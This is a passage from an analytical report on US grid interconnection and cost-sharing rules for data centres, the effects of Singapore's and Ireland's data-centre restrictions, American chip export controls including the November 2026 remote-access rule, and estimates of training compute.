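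The order suggests a 50 MW threshold for customers on high-voltage lines and studies lasting 60 to 90 days. White & Case list other requirements, including disclosure of similar requests, increasingly demanding proof of readiness as a study proceeds, and an agreement in which the customer guarantees a minimum payment towards the transmission owner's costs. This guarantee is meant to protect other customers if the data centre never opens, but it falls short of the department's 100% rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, also concluded that FERC had given the administration less than it wanted.

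FERC claimed exclusive power over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, because those studies determine which upgrades go into federally regulated rates. It left the states in charge of decisions about where to build and of retail sales, including which companies may sell power to a data centre. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would go further "if our hand is forced".

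The states have a good argument that they already regulate the rates households pay and can put data centres in a separate class, as Virginia's regulator did when it ordered Dominion to charge them more for transmission. But the cost of transmission lines is often shared across states, and Virginia's regulator can't decide how much of it an Ohio household pays. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's area, largely from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

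PJM had proposed to cut power during shortages to new large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Texas could impose a similar rule with one law because its main grid lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, whereas the 13 states in PJM's region would each have to act.

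The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new loads and new power stations together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). The review would take at least four times as long as FERC suggested for a large load, although a joint study could avoid some repeated work.

### Who pays for an upgrade

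Buckeye's figures imply about $1.2 billion of transmission investment per gigawatt of new demand. Suppose, for example, that a utility has a peak demand of 9 GW and its existing wires cost $900 million a year. Its two million households account for 4 GW of the peak, so if the utility divides costs in proportion to peak demand, each household pays $200 a year. Data centres then add 1 GW and need a $1.2 billion upgrade. Assume the utility recovers a tenth of that, or $120 million, each year.

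| What happens | Data centres pay per year | Each household pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| No data centres, no upgrade | – | $200 |
| Data centres pay for the upgrade and a share of the old wires | $210 million | $180 |
| All customers share both costs | $102 million | $204 |
| All customers share both costs, but the upgrade costs half as much | $96 million | $192 |
| The utility builds the upgrade and the data centres never open | nothing | $227 |

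Households gain most when the data centres pay for the upgrade, because they also take on a tenth of the cost of the existing wires. When everyone shares the cost of the upgrade, household bills fall if the new wires cost less per added megawatt of peak demand than the existing ones, which cost $100,000 a year per megawatt. If the new wires cost more than that, bills rise.

Households fare worst when the data centres don't appear, and FERC's minimum-payment agreements deal mainly with that risk. They do less about the difference between the second and third rows, which is worth $24 a year to each household and $108 million a year to the data centres. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order failed to address how upgrade costs are divided.

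In Texas, a customer's share of transmission costs has depended largely on how much power it used at the grid's busiest moment in each of four summer months. A data centre that runs on its own generators at those moments can avoid much of its share, though it uses the transmission lines all year. Senate Bill 6 required the state commission to consider whether that method still divides costs fairly.

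### Data centres and household bills

The strongest evidence that data centres have raised bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks, and the most expensive station it needs sets the price for all of them. A little extra demand can therefore raise the cost of all capacity. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated what the results of three auctions would have been without data centres. It attributed about $23 billion to data centres, roughly half the cost of capacity for the three years from June 2025.

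A 2025 study led by Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared electricity prices across the states between 2019 and 2024. Prices tended to rise less, or fall after inflation, in states where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of wires and power stations over more sales.

The IEA's distinction between places with spare power and places with tight supply explains how both findings can be true. The period Wiser studied ended before the high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, and for most of it many utilities had spare capacity. PJM now has too little. It expects peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. The two studies also measure different things. Data centres can lower the cost of wires per kWh while raising the price of generation, so the effect on the total bill depends on which is larger.

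Average electricity prices can also be misleading, because they can fall while households pay more. Suppose households use 40 billion kWh a year at 16 cents and businesses use 60 billion at 10 cents, for an average of 12.4 cents. If data centres then buy 20 billion kWh at 8 cents and the household price rises to 17 cents, the average falls to 12 cents.

PJM's auctions use forecasts of demand, so customers can pay for data centres before they open, and some forecasts have proved too high. After PJM fell short of its target for reserve capacity, it planned to buy extra supplies through a "backstop procurement". The White House and the 13 governors wanted the cost to fall on suppliers of new data centres that had neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to reduce their use in shortages. In September FERC approved only part of PJM's plan because of concerns about who would pay, according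 to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Utilities may have learned more about their customers, or become more cautious once a high forecast could leave someone with a large bill.

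### Flexible demand

Utilities build the grid for peak demand, so a data centre that can reduce its use in the busiest hours needs less new equipment and may connect before upgrades are finished. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new users went without 0.25% of the electricity they could use each year. The estimate covers generating capacity, so a congested local line could still rule out a particular site.

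For the 100 MW site, 0.25% is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year. Its hardware loses about $46,000 in value per hour, so the shutdown would waste about $1 million. A one-month wait for a connection would waste $33 million. An operator should therefore accept interruptions if they bring the site into service even a few weeks earlier. Backup generators would reduce the loss but cause some pollution. Interruptions are harder to accept for a company that answers customers' questions around the clock than for one that can pause a training run.

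Some grid operators now offer large users faster connection if they accept interruptions to their supply. On 5 June 2026 FERC approved a service from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, that lets large loads connect while they wait for upgrades or new generation. The operator can interrupt their supply, and the arrangement lasts at most seven years. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer an interruptible service to data centres that share a site with a power station. Foley & Lardner expects this to bring those data centres into service faster (*FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

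### Do the rules slow building?

For a company with money and a real project, connection rules like these will probably speed building more than they slow it. In the worked example, paying for the whole upgrade would cost a 100 MW site $10.8 million more a year than sharing the cost with everyone, which is 2.7% of the yearly cost of its hardware. Over ten years that adds up to $108 million, about as much as the site would lose by waiting just over three months for power. If paying got the site its power sooner by more than that, the company would be better off. Small developers who have to borrow for deposits would find the rules harder to meet, and speculators who hope to sell a place in the queue might give up.

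The evidence so far doesn't show that such rules clear a queue, but Texas's law hasn't had a fair test. The commission hadn't yet adopted its final standards when, fourteen months after the law passed, 474 GW of requests were waiting and the governor had stopped the process to find out which were real. A better test will be how many requests developers withdraw now that the standards apply, and how soon the first batch gets power.

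Fair charges could also reduce local opposition, since higher bills are one of the most common complaints about data centres. But they don't address noise or water use, and Abbott's audit included questions about water and effects on communities as well as money. A county that objects to a data centre for those reasons has little reason to change its mind when the developer pays for equipment such as a transformer.

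Faster studies also don't add generating capacity. With gas turbines scarce and PJM short of reserves, connecting data centres sooner could raise capacity prices for several years before new power stations open. Interruptible service would limit the increase, but FERC has rejected PJM's attempt to impose it on new data centres that don't bring their own generation. Unless states require interruptible service themselves, quicker connections could raise household bills and strengthen the case for pauses like New York's.

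## What happened after Singapore and Ireland restricted data centres

New York's pause began less than five months ago, too recently to show where companies will build instead. Two small countries restricted data centres much earlier. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator in effect closed the Dublin area to them at the end of 2021. Both governments were worried about electricity, not AI, and both have since allowed new data centres again, on stricter terms.

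### Singapore's pause and the rationing that followed

EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, attributed the pause to data centres' use of land, water and energy and to their carbon emissions. Data centres used 7% of Singapore's electricity when the pause began, according to 0xkaz (2026) in *Notes on JB*, a personal blog and so a weak source. That is far below Ireland's share, but Singapore is a city-state and has no empty region where it could put them.

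The pause stopped only new approvals, so operators could still build sites that the government had already authorised, according to DCD's *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. Singapore had 1,072 MW in operation by about January 2025, according to a trade-magazine article that BeBeez republished.

In July 2022 Singapore lifted the pause and invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity. A year later, EDB (2023) announced awards of about 80 MW. The winners were Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reported more than 20 bids. Officials hoped to release more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the second round did not open until December 2025, 29 months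 after the awards.

In August 2026, Singapore provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, again choosing from more than 20 proposals, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). The operators promised to run more than half of this capacity on green energy, and they must earn the top grade of Singapore's environmental certificate for data centres. Officials will decide in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round. Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules* reports that Singapore has also begun to regulate data centres' efficiency by law.

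In seven years, Singapore has awarded 280 MW, about a quarter of the capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Because capacity was scarce, the government could pick the four best offers out of 20 and hold the winners to their promises. It judged the second round partly on "strategic value to Singapore's digital economy", according to the official fact sheet quoted in Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. Rationing also tends to favour companies that are already in the country. All four winners in 2026 already ran several data centres in Singapore (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*).

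### Johor's growth across the border

Johor, the Malaysian state connected to Singapore by a causeway about a kilometre long, had almost no data centres when Singapore's pause began. By April 2026 its capital, Johor Bahru, had 850 MW completed, 1,800 MW under construction and 2,700 MW planned. These figures come from the property firm JLL, in a press article republished by TNB, Malaysia's main electricity company. JLL put the growth at 5,262% in about five years, which implies a starting point of 11 to 16 MW.

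Other counts differ widely. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic monitor AMRO, lists 397 MW of existing capacity in Johor and 899 MW to come. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites a pipeline of 8,542 MW. As in Texas and New York, the pipeline includes projects that may never be built.

The research firm DC Byte calls Johor a "spillover market" that emerged at the peak of Singapore's pause, with ByteDance and Sea Group, a Singaporean internet company, among its main customers. ByteDance also won a share of Singapore's 2023 awards, so at least one large company wanted capacity on both sides of the border.

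But Johor had other attractions. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* put Singapore's construction costs at $14.53 per watt in 2025, the second highest in the world. The building for a 100 MW site would cost about $1.45 billion at that price, compared with roughly $1 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure. Malaysia also offered tax incentives and had spare power. Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore* reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated the Malaysian peninsula's reserve margin (generating capacity beyond peak demand) at around 25%.

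### How much of that growth the pause can explain

The table gives a rough estimate of what Singapore might have built without the pause and compares it with JLL's figures for Johor Bahru. The estimate applies 17% annual growth, JLL's figure for data-centre capacity across Asia and the Pacific since 2020, to Singapore's 1,072 MW. It probably overstates what the pause displaced, because Singapore had less than 1,072 MW in 2019 and some of the growth happened anyway at authorised sites.

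| Growth that Singapore gave up | Capacity that moved to Johor | Share of the 850 MW completed | Share of the 5,350 MW completed, under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, half of it moved to Johor | 320 MW | 38% | 6% |
| Three years, all of it moved to Johor | 645 MW | 76% | 12% |
| Six years, all of it moved to Johor | 1,680 MW | more than all | 31% |

The last row counts the rationing since 2022 as a continuation of the pause. That scenario is hard to believe, because Singapore would have needed land and power for another 1,680 MW, and it had paused because it was short of both. The first two rows are more plausible, and on their assumptions the pause could explain roughly half of the capacity Johor had running by early 2026, but only about a tenth of everything built and planned there.

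Johor has several campuses that will each exceed 100 MW when complete, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), whereas Singapore's largest recent awards were 50 MW. AMRO thinks that Singapore's conditions may suit operators that rent space to many small customers but make less financial sense for the biggest cloud companies. Much of the later AI demand would therefore have gone to Johor, or somewhere like it, even if Singapore had never stopped approving sites.

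Data centres attract cables, suppliers and skilled workers, which attract more data centres. If Singapore's pause brought the first few hundred megawatts to Johor, it may also have caused some of the later growth, which a calculation based on displaced megawatts would leave out. JLL's Sum Chun Kit now says that Johor has "clearly moved beyond being a spillover market", as quoted in NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. That could mean the pause no longer matters, or that it started growth that now sustains itself.

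The strain on resources moved as well, because a pause that protects one place's grid and water can put pressure on its neighbour's. TechRepublic reports that only 0.7% of Johor's rentable data-centre space is vacant and that power and water are becoming tight. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists community opposition among the challenges in Malaysia.

### Ireland closes Dublin's grid

Ireland's problem was larger relative to its grid. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015. In each of the four years to 2021, their growth added as much demand as 140,000 households, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries says industry group* (2024). EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the transmission grid, issued seven warnings about tight supply within 12 months.

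In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), set conditions for new connections rather than imposing an explicit moratorium, RTÉ reported. EirGrid applied them strictly. Just before Christmas it began telling operators that it would connect no new sites in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. It had been considering applications from just under 30 projects and closed most of those applications, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. About 99% of Ireland's data-centre capacity is around Dublin, so the regional restriction worked much like a national one.

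New gas connections stopped as well in 2022, which made it harder to burn gas on site instead, as some American developers do. The government also opposed "islanded" sites, which have no link to the electricity grid and run mainly on their own fossil-fuel plants.

### Electricity use kept rising

The restriction did not stop data centres' electricity use from growing.

| Year | Data centres' use (billion kWh) | Share of metered electricity |
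|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5.3 | 18% |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 23% |

The 2022 share comes from Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*, and the later figures come from the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. Both articles reported official statistics. Irish data centres' electricity use rose by about 44% in the three years after 2022. In 2025 it rose by 10%, while all other customers' use rose by 2%, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Electricity consumption by data centres increased by 10%, figures show*. Data centres now use about the same share of electricity in Ireland as in Oregon.

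The growth occurred because EirGrid went on connecting projects that already had contracts and because existing sites had a lot of unused capacity. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), commissioned by the Irish enterprise department, counted 1,543 MW of installed computing capacity in 2024. Data centres' electricity use that year works out at an average of 794 MW, including cooling, or about half of that capacity. Operators could therefore install more servers in their existing buildings.

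The restriction probably slowed growth, though. Data centres added about 1.2 billion kWh of demand in 2022 and 0.7 billion in 2025. KPMG expected that if EirGrid signed no new contracts, only another 300 MW would open between 2025 and 2030, a rise of about 3% a year. A grid restriction like this takes effect slowly, and New York's exemption for complete applications could similarly delay the effects of its pause.

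### The new connection policy

In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, published a policy that let developers apply again. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the most power it may draw from the grid. Within six years of opening, it must also match at least 80% of its annual electricity use with new renewable generation in Ireland.

The rules depend on the size of a site's grid connection, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). A site with a connection of roughly 10 MW or more needs a power plant or battery that has its own grid connection and meter and sells into the electricity market. Smaller sites, down to about 1 MW, need a generator behind their own meter. Developers must count capacity after "de-rating", a reduction that allows for times when a plant is unavailable.

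A 100 MW data centre would need a gas plant of about 111 MW if the plant counted at 90% of its nominal size. At an illustrative $2 million per megawatt, the plant would cost about $220 million, or about 7% of the cost of the site itself, though the plant would earn money from selling power. If the data centre ran at 70% of capacity, it would also need about 490 million kWh of renewable electricity a year. Producing that would take a wind farm of about 187 MW, assuming it averaged 30% of its maximum output.

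The data centre can't start operating until its matching generation is ready. If the data centre misses the renewable target after six years, EirGrid can cut its connection or end the contract, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP*. The law firm puts the wait for a connection offer at seven and a half months if the generation already has its own offer, and up to 18 months if it doesn't.

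Wind developers and the data-centre industry welcomed the policy, but environmental groups objected because a site can rely on fossil fuels for its first six years. Jerry Mac Evilly of Friends of the Earth called the matching rule "merely an accounting exercise" in RTÉ's *80% of data centre energy must come from renewables*. That is too harsh, since the rule should lead to wind and solar farms that would not otherwise be built. But data centres also run on calm nights, and KPMG accepts in its report that Ireland will need fossil-fuel plants at such times until it has enough storage or other low-carbon power. So the policy will probably raise gas use in its early years.

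Three environmental groups sued the regulator in April 2026, arguing that the policy breaks Irish and European law, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The High Court let the case proceed. EirGrid is accepting applications anyway but warns developers that they apply at their own risk. In October 2026, an industry lobbyist was still complaining about grid connection delays, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026).

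### What Ireland lost, delayed and kept

Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, says that uncertainty over the rules diverted tens of billions of euros to other countries. Its chairman, Maurice Mortell, named the UK, the Nordic countries, central Europe and the Mediterranean as destinations in RTÉ's *Call for clarity on Ireland's data centre policy*. The group gave no breakdown and has an interest in reporting a large number. The total is not absurd, though, because just under 30 projects could easily have come to a gigawatt, which would be enough to reach it at Epoch AI's typical cost.

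Some of the slowdown had other causes. KPMG found that development and capacity growth peaked in 2020, a year before the restriction. Some of the investment may also have been delayed rather than lost. Arthur Cox reports that grid companies, in early soundings, found potential demand for another 5.8 GW, almost four times what Ireland had in 2024. Developers' plans are a poor forecast of what will be built, as the Texas queue shows, but they suggest that the industry had not given up on Ireland after four years of restriction.

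The clearest loss is construction work. KPMG's figures imply that building data centres supported about 10,900 Irish jobs in 2024, and the firm projected that these jobs would fall to zero by 2030 without new connection contracts. Sites that opened in the meantime would add only 928 operations jobs. Irish builders kept some of the work by following the investment abroad, and earned about €2.1 billion in 2024 from building data centres elsewhere in Europe.

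Larger claims about jobs and tax need more caution. KPMG estimates that data centres "underpin" 876,000 jobs, almost a third of Irish employment, but this figure includes jobs in six sectors that rely heavily on them. A bank that uses an existing data centre would not close if the grid operator refused to connect a new one. The Irish Examiner's *Data centres 'help secure 94k Irish jobs'* reports KPMG's warning that limits on development could cost €1.6 billion a year in employment taxes by 2030. That is almost six times the €280 million that building and running data centres brought in during 2024, so most of the projected loss must come from assumptions about other businesses.

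The technology companies have so far stayed in Ireland. Foreign-owned firms exported €262 billion of computer services from the country in 2024, three years into the restriction. The economists Jim Power and Gerard O'Neill warn that Ireland could still miss the current wave of AI investment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish data centres 'demonised' despite their 'critical role' in ICT sector*. The export figures don't refute them, because a company can keep its Irish headquarters for years while expanding elsewhere.

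### What the two countries gave up, and whether the United States would

Singapore gave up buildings, construction jobs and some tax revenue, but kept much of the valuable work. According to an industry report described in w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*, it remains the region's main network hub and the preferred place for services that need a fast response. Singapore also lost the power to set conditions for the sites that went to Johor, where its efficiency law does not apply.

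Singapore and Ireland had no control over leading AI models to lose when they restricted data centres. Their influence over technology companies comes largely from things other than hosting data centres. Ireland's data-protection regulator, for example, supervises several of the largest American firms for the whole European Union because their European headquarters are in Ireland, wherever their servers are.

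The United States has more at stake than Singapore or Ireland did. If an American company trained its best model abroad, American law would still apply to the company, but a foreign government could inspect the building, cut off its power or seize the equipment. The model's files would also be stored abroad. Neither Singapore nor Ireland had to weigh that risk, so their experience offers little evidence about it.

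Moving would also be harder on an American scale. Companies moving 10 GW out of the United States would need almost 12 times the data centre capacity that Johor Bahru had completed by April 2026. In practice, moving from Singapore to Johor is more like moving from Ohio to Pennsylvania than from Ohio to another continent. But training a model doesn't require a fast connection to customers, so a company could do it much farther away than a bank in Singapore could put its payment systems.

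### The missing comparison

Relocation is hard to measure because there is no good comparison for what would have happened without Singapore's pause or with a stronger grid in Dublin. Mortell compares Dublin with Amsterdam, Frankfurt, London and Paris, but Amsterdam imposed its own pause in 2019. Malaysia's growth of about 70% a year is well above the region's 17%, but it started from a very small base. The AI boom also began around the time Singapore lifted its pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

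Records of individual projects would be more useful than national totals. EirGrid had applications from just under 30 projects and closed most of them. Someone could find out how many of those developers then built the same amount abroad, how soon, and where. Mortell would have a strong case if most built in Sweden or Spain within two years, but if most never built anywhere, the restriction mainly removed speculative requests.

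Even without such records, Johor shows that investment can cross a border within a few years when the other side has land, spare power and a government that wants it. Ireland's losses seem to have been spread over many countries. In both cases, most of the traceable investment went to friendly neighbours. Neither country's experience can show whether a limit in the United States would help China.

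## Controls on chips and on the computing power used for training

While Singapore and Ireland restricted data centres on their own land, the United States has spent four years trying to restrict China's computing power by controlling who may buy advanced AI chips. These export controls are meant to slow China without restricting American developers. They may also help American developers, since chips that can't go to China are available to other buyers. A limit on the compute used for training would apply to a country's own companies, and to foreign ones only if their governments adopted it too. The competition argument therefore counts against training limits but in favour of export controls, as long as the controls work. Some proposals combine domestic restrictions with export controls, including a federal bill that would pause new data centres and also has a clause on chip exports.

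### From a ban to a revenue share

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded by designing weaker chips that met the rules. A year later the bureau tightened the rules. Its licence requirement for chipmaking equipment, which had covered exports to China and Macau, was extended to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

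President Trump then began to allow some sales in return for a share of the proceeds. In April 2025 the administration stopped NVIDIA from selling China the H20, one of its weaker chips, but later allowed the sales for 15% of the revenue. By late 2025 it had agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA until November 2026, told two House committees that Trump had asked for 50% of the proceeds and settled for 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

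The bureau had by default refused licences for such chips. In January 2026 it began judging applications case by case, subject to conditions including testing in the United States and proof of sufficient supply for American buyers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Few of the chips have reached Chinese buyers. The US government has licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s (BigGo Finance, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*, 2026), but in July a US official described the quantity delivered as very small (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and a 25% share of that would bring the government about $600 million. NVIDIA then stopped shipping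 the chips without explaining why.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. If the company had sold all of them for $2.4 billion, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the chips were still unsold or the count is too high. Both reports suggest, though, that Beijing has limited the trade at least as much as Washington has.

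### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use banned chips without importing any. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy servers containing the chips, install them in Johor and rent them out. Engineers in China could then send their data and code over the internet, train a model on the servers and download it. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill to stop this, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

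Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. After the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether a subsidiary in a country like Malaysia needed a licence. On 31 May 2026, the bureau said that such subsidiaries had needed one since 2023, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. Quartz (2026) reported that the chips included Blackwells, the generation that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms.

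The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and covers the renting of computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if the sales are reported.

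Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A GB300 scores about 60,000, so the limit is 200 GB300s, or fewer than three racks. The limit applies to a data centre's total for all such customers, and data centres networked to work as one are counted together.

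The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see online. This could be a serious gap, because the same chips can train a language model.

Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

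An administration can reverse a rule like this far more easily than a law, which helps to explain why Congress wants to legislate. The House's annual defence bill now includes three measures on chips, and in early December Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for sales to China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track chips to catch diversion, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House separately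 passed Lawler's bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

### What Chinese developers have lost

Some Chinese developers have said that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge than its American rivals partly because it was trained with less compute.

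Evidence about the November rule is more recent and mostly anonymous. People familiar with Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). The forecast is weaker evidence than the dropped deal, because it is a prediction by people who may want the rule relaxed.

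Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for a new flagship model. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a more capable model's answers. The rule was too new to have caused much of the delay, but the source thought the rule could push the release into 2027.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported that the model approached the performance of leading American systems despite the company's limited computing resources, which could mean that the controls failed to hold Moonshot back. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's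 Fable model (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Huang disagreed with the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got around the controls, and Kimi K3 is little evidence of how well the company could have done without American chips and models.

Estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to show how many chips get past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he told the House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not deny that it had occurred. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From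 Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) calls this an admission, which slightly overstates what he said.

The rule may already have helped companies outside China. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. By one index, the price of renting an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell chip, fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. We would expect prices to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, though a change of that size could have other causes.

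### Do the controls help China's chipmakers?

NVIDIA and other critics argue that export controls will eventually backfire. They say Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can make the sales that NVIDIA can't and spend the money on better chips. Chinese engineers also learn to write software for Huawei's hardware, which makes it easier to do without NVIDIA's. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

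China's production of AI chips is small but growing. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has about four fifths of the rated speed of an H200, so the 580,000 H200s that Washington licensed would provide about a fifth more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026.

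Beijing nevertheless restricted imports of the H200. This supports part of the critics' case, since four years of changing American rules gave China a good reason not to depend on American chips. But it also weakens their case for allowing sales, because Beijing continued to favour its own industry even when the United States offered to sell.

A ban on NVIDIA's chips brings Huawei sales it would otherwise lose if Huawei is short of customers. But if Chinese companies would buy every chip Huawei can make anyway, the ban mainly reduces the total number of chips in China. The second case seems closer to the truth for now, because Chinese companies' demand for computing is growing and several of them bought about 10,000 H200s each when they could. That makes the limits on chipmaking equipment especially important, since they restrict how fast China can replace the chips it can't import.

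### How much compute a training run uses

Domestic rules usually count arithmetic operations, and developers can estimate the total before they start:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

If the 100 MW site described earlier used its 39,000 GB300 chips to train one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. The estimate assumes 40% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

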